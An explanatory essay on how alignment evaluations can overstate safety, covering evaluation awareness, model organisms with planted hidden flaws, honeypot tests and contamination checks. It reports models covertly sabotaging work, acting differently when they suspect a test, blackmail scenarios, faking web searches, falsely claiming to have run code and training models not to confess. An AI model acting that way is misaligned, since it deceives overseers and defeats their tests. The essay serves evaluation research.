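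*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes direct evidence that the swap can occur, from an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was being tested, and in some cases it then became more likely to misbehave in honeypots.

Other results point to a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's statements about being tested have limited influence on what it does. Kissane and colleagues saw no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks when the tests became more realistic. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain a situation is real, and their tests were still far from that convincing.

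A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better either. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but they raise the possibility that a model sometimes misbehaves because it thinks the situation is fictional. If so, the test would make the model look worse than it is.

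Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by looking for statements such as "this may be a test" in a model's reasoning, which misses any recognition the model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compares such statements with signals inside six open models. In each model, it finds a direction in the internal activity that separates test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did.

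The internal signal does not prove hidden awareness. The test questions came from an honesty benchmark and the real messages from a public collection of chats, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style or subject. But when Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal, most of the models they altered talked more often about being tested, which suggests that the signal is related to the idea of a test.

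A model might also behave better in tests without thinking about them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that the knowledge about evaluations models pick up in training may make them act more safely, even when they never mention a test. This would resemble the knowledge overfitting that ARC Prize suspected on its grid puzzles, where familiarity would improve a model's score on items it had never seen.

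Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a commercial frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a standard way to measure how well a model recognises tests and how easy a particular test is to recognise. These need to be measured separately because a model may recognise one test but not another.

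### Planted flaws in place of natural ones

Researchers may want to test the methods for finding bad behaviour rather than a model's behaviour itself. Ideally, they would use a model that had become misaligned on its own and was hiding it, but to check whether an auditor had found the misalignment, they would need to know what it was in advance. They therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

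AuditBench contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

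The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On average across the tools it could use, it found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the models had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% when they had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours.

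The tools' usefulness also differed between the two groups. With a tool that had the model continue text outside the usual chat format, the investigator reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only the first group would have greatly overestimated how useful this tool was on the second. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group is more like future frontier models, and recommend testing on many kinds of models.

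Planted flaws may be too easy to find, partly because training on a single narrow subject leaves obvious marks inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found such traces by comparing their internal activity with that of the original models. A flaw that developed gradually, among millions of unrelated examples, might leave no such trace.

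Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery* by using seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks in models, including a fixation on submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so differences in how easily auditors found it would not simply reflect how often the models showed it.

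For their most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the large, varied set of examples that the model's developers had used in an earlier stage of training. The resulting models were often harder to read with tools that inspect internal activity, and quirks that one model had learned from another model's answers were usually much harder still. They conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on current model organisms as stand-ins. Their models were very small, with about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

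Careless training can also make an audit look harder than it should be. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some models in existing collections had lost broader abilities. One group, trained to answer only yes or no about buying a car, gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would learn nothing by asking, but only because the training had damaged the models' ability to explain themselves. A misaligned commercial model could presumably still hold a conversation.

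Wang and colleagues then re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study. They found the quirks more easily with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into likely words, when the models had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So realistic training can hide a quirk from a tool, while preserving a model's abilities can make the quirk easier to find with the same tool. Both studies suggest that audit results depend on how researchers build the model organism, but it remains unclear whether current results are too optimistic or too pessimistic about natural flaws.

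The best evidence that a method can carry over to natural behaviour comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), who also tested theirs on it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* rests on the idea that a model should quickly relearn something it already tends to do. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allows only a small share of its parameters to change. If the model still picks up the behaviour, it probably already had the tendency.

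This separated model organisms from ordinary models in cases where ten standard prompting attacks had failed. Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that produced it. When only 5% of the numbers in the added training layers could change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had never found.

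The comparison is encouraging, but the two control behaviours may be harder to teach for other reasons. A false report of running code looks much like an ordinary helpful answer, whereas developers usually train models specifically against abuse and dangerous advice. Kane and colleagues also knew which behaviour to look for, and they did not compare their method with other techniques in a realistic audit, where the auditor would have to work out what to suspect. An auditor using the method doesn't need to know what triggers a flaw, but must suspect the flaw and write examples of it.

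## How to detect the swap in an alignment evaluation

Seven checks can show whether an alignment score supports the claim based on it. A reader can do the first with only a published report, while others need new scenarios, the developer's training data or records of real use. A failed check usually shows where the claim goes too far, but passing all seven doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### 1. Compare the claim with the test

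This check compares the claim with a description of the test on five points: the problems, the form of the answer, the preparation, the scoring and the conditions. Wherever the two differ, the person making the claim needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

Suppose someone claims that Claude Haiku 4.5 acts ethically when it works alone, because it had a perfect score on Anthropic's honeypots.

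| Part | The claim | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Any conflict the model meets at work | Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone |
| Form of the answer | Actions | Actions |
| Preparation | No practice on the situation | Training on near-copies |
| Scoring | Every unethical action counts | Taking the planted opportunity counts |
| Conditions | Real companies and real tools | A simulation |

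Only the form of the answer matches, and in a test made of written questions even that would differ. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

Differences in scoring are easy to overlook. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in open-source software, and an automatic grader checks whether each fix works. In a real project, the software's maintainers decide whether to accept a fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the two standards and found that maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the automatic grader.

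The check fails when the claim is too vague. For example, "The model is aligned" doesn't specify any problems or scoring, so there is nothing to compare. In that case, it helps to ask what result would have counted against the claim.

### 2. Measure the gap on a ladder of tests

One way to detect the swap is to run the same model, with the same scoring and harness, on sets of scenarios that are progressively less like its training material. A useful sequence is near-copies of that material, new scenarios of the same kind, scenarios by independent authors, and records of real use.

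*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) uses a simpler version with two rungs. For safety, factuality and three other qualities, it calculates a "generalisation gap" between a test set that resembles the training data and one that doesn't. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that this two-way split is too coarse, because it matters how far a new situation is from the training data. With more rungs, an evaluator can see roughly where good behaviour starts to break down.

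The calculation is the transfer gap between two rungs. If rung *a* has score *s*ₐ, chance level *c*ₐ and *n*ₐ independent items, and rung *b* likewise, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its random error, is

√[ *s*ₐ(1 − *s*ₐ) / (*n*ₐ(1 − *c*ₐ)²) + *s*ᵦ(1 − *s*ᵦ) / (*n*ᵦ(1 − *c*ᵦ)²) ]

Luck alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors. SVM-Mimic's gap of 0.29 came from 1,800 Bongard-LOGO problems and about 200 hand-made ones. If each problem counts as one independent question, the standard error is about 0.07, and the true gap could be between about 0.15 and 0.43. Over nine tenths of the variance in this estimate comes from the small hand-made set, so generating more variants would hardly reduce it.

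Two tests can be very similar and still give different results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice that they presented as teaching material. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included a cue about teaching. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI in a sabotage scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude.

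A ladder can mislead in two ways. Scenarios on a higher rung may be harder, which would create a gap even without any special preparation. The model may also recognise every rung as a test, in which case four reassuring scores would only show how it behaves when it suspects a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for that effect in their anti-scheming study because more varied scenarios would not have removed it.

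### What fresh items have revealed

Maths tests are a good example of how researchers can separate difficulty from familiarity, because their answers are easy to check. Studies of these tests use variants to expose a weakness in the original test rather than replace it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Researchers at Scale AI had people write the problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match. People who saw one GSM1k problem among four GSM8K problems picked it out 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models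 released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Since the new problems were no harder, a lower score on them suggested that a model had partly memorized the old ones. Some models' scores dropped by as much as 8%, but those of the strongest models hardly dropped. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to GSM8K's test questions, as they would if those questions had been in their training data. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so its old score had overstated a real ability.

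In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's scores on the new versions. Adding an irrelevant clause that seemed relevant lowered scores by up to 65%.

GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in a model's scores across its 50 question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. This is weaker evidence, because chance alone could produce such a gap. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread would be smaller if the model always solved some question templates and always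 failed others, but some spread is normal.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor with better controls. It used GPT-5 to turn each existing problem into a program that picks new numbers and computes the answer. It tested 16 models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on two control sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change |
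|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely known) | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less known) | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely known) | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, known for longer) | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

If the rewriting had made problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should also have fallen. The drop was twice as large for the older AIME problems, and this pattern held when two other models wrote the programs. In one failure, a model reused a step that depended on the original problem's square grid, although the new grid was not square.

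The evidence for familiarity is strong, but the size of the effect is less certain than the reported interval suggests. The interval for AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects differences among the 16 models but not the uncertainty from having only 30 original problems.

Results without such controls are harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE test with slightly modified versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to the original tasks. That is plausible, but the modifications may also have made the tasks harder. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older coding test and 0% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE is also harder, so a weak model could score 0% on it even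 if it had no unfair help on the older test.

Sometimes the change in accuracy is too small to need much explanation. In *EngiBench* (2025), minor changes to engineering problems lowered average accuracy from 82.9% to 81.5%. The paper takes this as a sign of shallow generalisation, but a 1.4-point drop is weak evidence for that.

An alignment evaluator can use a model that never trained on near-copies as a control. If this model misbehaves about equally often on the near-copies and on the independent scenarios, the two sets are probably of similar difficulty. A gap between the trained model's misbehavior rates on the two sets would then be much more likely to come from its training.

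### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has trained a model on near-copies of a honeypot, and the model takes the bad action in 0 of 300 new near-copies but in 12 of 300 scenarios by independent authors.

If 300 runs on near-copies produce no bad actions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad actions on near-copies is below about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. For *n* clean runs, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

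On the independent scenarios, the observed rate is 12/300, or 4%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion (Wilson's) runs from 2.3% to 6.9%.

The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If both sets produced bad actions at the same rate, each of the twelve would be equally likely to fall in either set. The chance of all twelve falling among the independent scenarios would be about (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Fisher's exact test, which accounts for each scenario containing at most one bad action, gives about 1 in 4,600. Counting an equally extreme result in the other direction doubles the chance to about 1 in 2,300.

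The transfer gap is 4 percentage points. The standard error formula doesn't work well here because it gives a score of zero a standard error of zero. Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives an interval of 1.9 to 6.9 points.

The 1% bound applies only to near-copies because the calculation treats the 300 runs as random draws from a larger pool of near-copies, which doesn't include the independent scenarios. If the developer ran 30,000 near-copies and saw no bad action, the bound would fall to 0.01%, but the best estimate for the independent scenarios would still be 4%. That estimate likewise applies only to the kind of scenarios these authors write.

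The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. In Cheng and colleagues' study, experts found no errors in 209 new maths questions, which would put the error rate below 1.4% if the questions were independent. But the questions came from only 149 programs, and counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0%. Similarly, if the developer's 300 near-copies came from 30 templates, the cautious bound would be 3/30, or 10%.

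### The top rung: records of real use

Scenarios are a poor way to measure very rare behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without the behaviour occurring. Companies with many users have enough conversations to measure such rates.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded the new model's real conversations the same way, so they could compare the test results with the behaviour the test was supposed to predict.

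The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, those in which a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the right direction for 7.

The test was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the test's software and the real product's, so even a test built from real conversations can become unreliable if the conditions change.

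In these simulations, the model also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This makes the top rung useful even when no lower rung shows a problem.

Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on these chats were off by a factor of about three on average for three recent models. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the others. Public chats are therefore a reasonable substitute for other chats but a poor one for work with tools.

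### 3. Retrain without the near-variants

This check needs the training data, a way to pick out the near-variants, and enough computing power to retrain the model. The evaluator trains one version of the model with the near-variants and another with the same amount of unrelated material in their place, then compares the two on the original test and on a broader one. If the near-variants raise only the score on the original test, the improvement is narrow. On Omniglot, this kind of retraining showed how much a network depended on rotated characters.

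Developers can save money by starting from a finished model and adding the near-variants, as Kutasov and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4. Kutasov's team repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 conversations in every dataset and got similar results, so dataset size doesn't explain why some datasets worked better.

The researchers also left out individual steps in making the small dataset of advice about ethical dilemmas. With every step included, the misalignment rate was about 1%. It rose to 2% when Claude did not revise the users' questions and to 19% when Claude did not revise its answers to fit its constitution. The subject of the conversations evidently mattered much less than the quality of the answers.

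The check can fail because near-variants are hard to find, especially if a model has reworded them. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so one run of each version may not be enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mostly used one run per condition and acknowledges this limit. It studied alignment training done before the usual final stages and found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned. An evaluator should therefore test the finished model as well as the version straight out of safety training.

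### What outsiders can see of the training data

Most outside evaluators cannot retrain a commercial model or search its training data. Cheng and colleagues point out that only developers hold the data needed to confirm contamination. Public descriptions of the data don't help much. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had said only that the data included material from the public internet, partners, users, and its own trainers.

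Outsiders can often test the model itself. OpenAI says that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 for scheming and deception. But being able to question a model, even before its release, doesn't tell evaluators whether its training included near-copies of the test. A developer can agree to show a particular evaluator more, on terms that vary.

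A developer could help evaluators detect the swap by stating which published tests it imitated in training, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It could also give them a version of the model from just before that training, so they could measure the difference themselves. It could do both without sharing the training data.

Without such help, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) checks whether published scores on a benchmark rise after its release when scores on another benchmark do not. A sudden rise on only one benchmark would be suspicious, but it could also mean that developers improved the ability it measures.

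### 4. Remove the part that should matter

An evaluator can detect the swap by removing from each test item the information a solver should need, then scoring the system again. After correction for chance, the score should be about zero. If it stays high, the system is using other information. The networks that solved RAVEN from the answer options were doing this.

A simple version of this check uses no model. The R-Judge test asks a model to read records of an AI agent's actions and label each one safe or unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

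R-Judge's main score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690.

Models with very different accuracy on safe records can therefore have almost the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, and its other published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records gives 0.76 for o3-mini, 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.50 for a model that always gives the same answer.

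A honeypot should test how a model responds to temptation. If the evaluator removes the email about the affair, the model has nothing to use for blackmail and will get a perfect score. A model that overlooks the email will too. The evaluator should therefore calculate the rate of bad actions among the runs in which the model read the email and responded to it in some way. If that happened in only 60 of 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/60, or 5%, instead of 3/300, or 1%.

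This check can mislead when the remaining text gives away the missing part. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid an answer option from multiple-choice questions and asked three models to fill it in. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established ones, which suggests that they remembered some of the latter. But according to the paper, patterns in some new questions may have helped the models guess, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model remembered the question.

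### 5. Ask for the reason and test whether behaviour follows it

This check requires the model's stated reason for an action and new cases in which that reason and a rival explanation predict different actions. Cases where both predict the same action can't distinguish between them. The evaluator then measures the share of new cases in which the model acts as its stated reason predicts.

Suppose a model refuses to blackmail an employee and explains that blackmail would be wrong. But it may have refused because the scenario resembles a famous test. To check, the evaluator can write two more cases. The first changes the setting and the kind of pressure, but threatening someone would still be wrong. The second looks just like the famous test, but reporting what the email contains would be right. A model that follows its stated reason should refuse to make the threat in the first case and report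 the email's contents in the second.

Langenfeld and colleagues tied behaviour to the stated rule in Bongard's problems by turning the rule into a program. Nobody can turn "act ethically" into a program, but the method works for narrower rules. If a model's stated rule is never to send investors a figure the lawyer hasn't approved, ordinary software can check every message against the list of approved figures.

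The check is more important when a model has been trained on written principles. Kutasov and colleagues see a risk that a model trained on documents about its constitution will memorise them without adopting the values they describe. Such a model would give excellent reasons when interviewed, regardless of how it behaved when carrying out tasks.

Recognising harm and avoiding it seem to be separate abilities. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out when asked. Across 18 models, the share of safe records a model recognised had almost no relation to its safety score on AgentHarm (a rank correlation of 0.02, where 1 would mean the same order). Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the 18 at recognising safe records but had the best safety score on AgentHarm. Neither score can therefore be used in place of the other, though the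 tests use different situations, so the comparison doesn't show a model breaking its own rules.

Asking a model for its reason can change what it does, and the model can make up a good reason afterwards. The evaluator should run some cases without asking for a reason and compare the actions.

### 6. Keep a hidden set written by outsiders

People outside the training team write new scenarios and keep them from the developer. The transfer gap is calculated as before, but between the public and hidden scenarios. A small gap is good evidence that the developer did not tune the model to the details of the public ones. But if the hidden scenarios closely imitate the public ones, they will miss the same problems, just as unpublished ARC puzzles can belong to familiar types.

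Hidden tests do leak. The Terminal-Bench tests check an agent's work against rules the agent never sees. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions didn't mention them. During normal work, the model stated hidden rules like these in 9 of 63 tasks, while its previous version did so in 1.

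A hidden set can become unreliable even if nobody leaks an item. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true rate of 4%, and tests them all on the same 300 hidden scenarios. If luck affects each version separately, the best version would typically show a rate of about 2% by chance alone. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the model will look about twice as safe as it is. The outsiders should limit the number of attempts and save some scenarios for the final version.

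Zhang and colleagues kept a small reserve of GSM1k problems that they never sent to any company, in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Making such a promise early lets others check the work once the test is no longer needed.

Public tests become unreliable even faster. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro. In May, VentureBeat suggested that SWE-bench Pro might be contaminated too, and presented DeepSWE as a better test. By November, researchers were treating DeepSWE as the familiar test and measuring how far scores fell on modified versions.

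### 7. Check whether gains on the variant predict gains on the original

A variant that works for one model may not work for others. Testing whether gains on the variant carry over to the original requires scores for many models on both tests, ideally for successive versions of the same model. The evaluator can then calculate how much each test's score changed between versions and check whether the changes are correlated. On Bongard's problems, only 5% to 25% of each gain from adjusting the features carried over to the original. Alignment evaluations usually have to use records of real use or a good hidden test set in place of the original.

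A correlation between two benchmarks can be badly wrong when it is measured on only a few models. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge seemed negatively correlated (−0.64), but that pattern disappeared with 18 models. When they picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the selections gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

General capability can also raise both scores. Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), an audit from the Center for AI Safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the audit as comparing claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues summarise its result as showing that apparent progress on safety can be entangled with general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in knowledge and reasoning as an improvement in safety.

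Their own results suggest that some safety scores may largely track capability, but others don't. A model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.76 with its main R-Judge score but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records it recognised. On scenarios about blackmail and leaking secrets, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (−0.44).

A weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm's score counts a harmful task as avoided whether the model refuses it or attempts it and fails. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an extreme example in which GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

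The usual correction is to rank the models on capability and on both safety tests, remove the part of each safety ranking that capability predicts, and correlate what is left. After this correction, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The agreement is reassuring, but only about whether models go along with harmful requests, since both tests measure that. The estimate is also very uncertain because it comes from 19 models, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97.

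Desai and colleagues found that correlations among tests of the same safety trait (refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content) were often close to zero or negative, whereas tests of the same capability generally ranked models alike. A word like "bias" may cover several different traits, so they don't conclude that the tests are badly made. An evaluator who replaces one bias test with another still needs to check that the two agree.

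Sheahan and Carroll report the most encouraging result. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked five OpenAI models by how often it occurred on WildChat and how often it occurred in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated audits, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

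That is surprising, because Petri tests for rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also appears when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about sabotage or deception. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.
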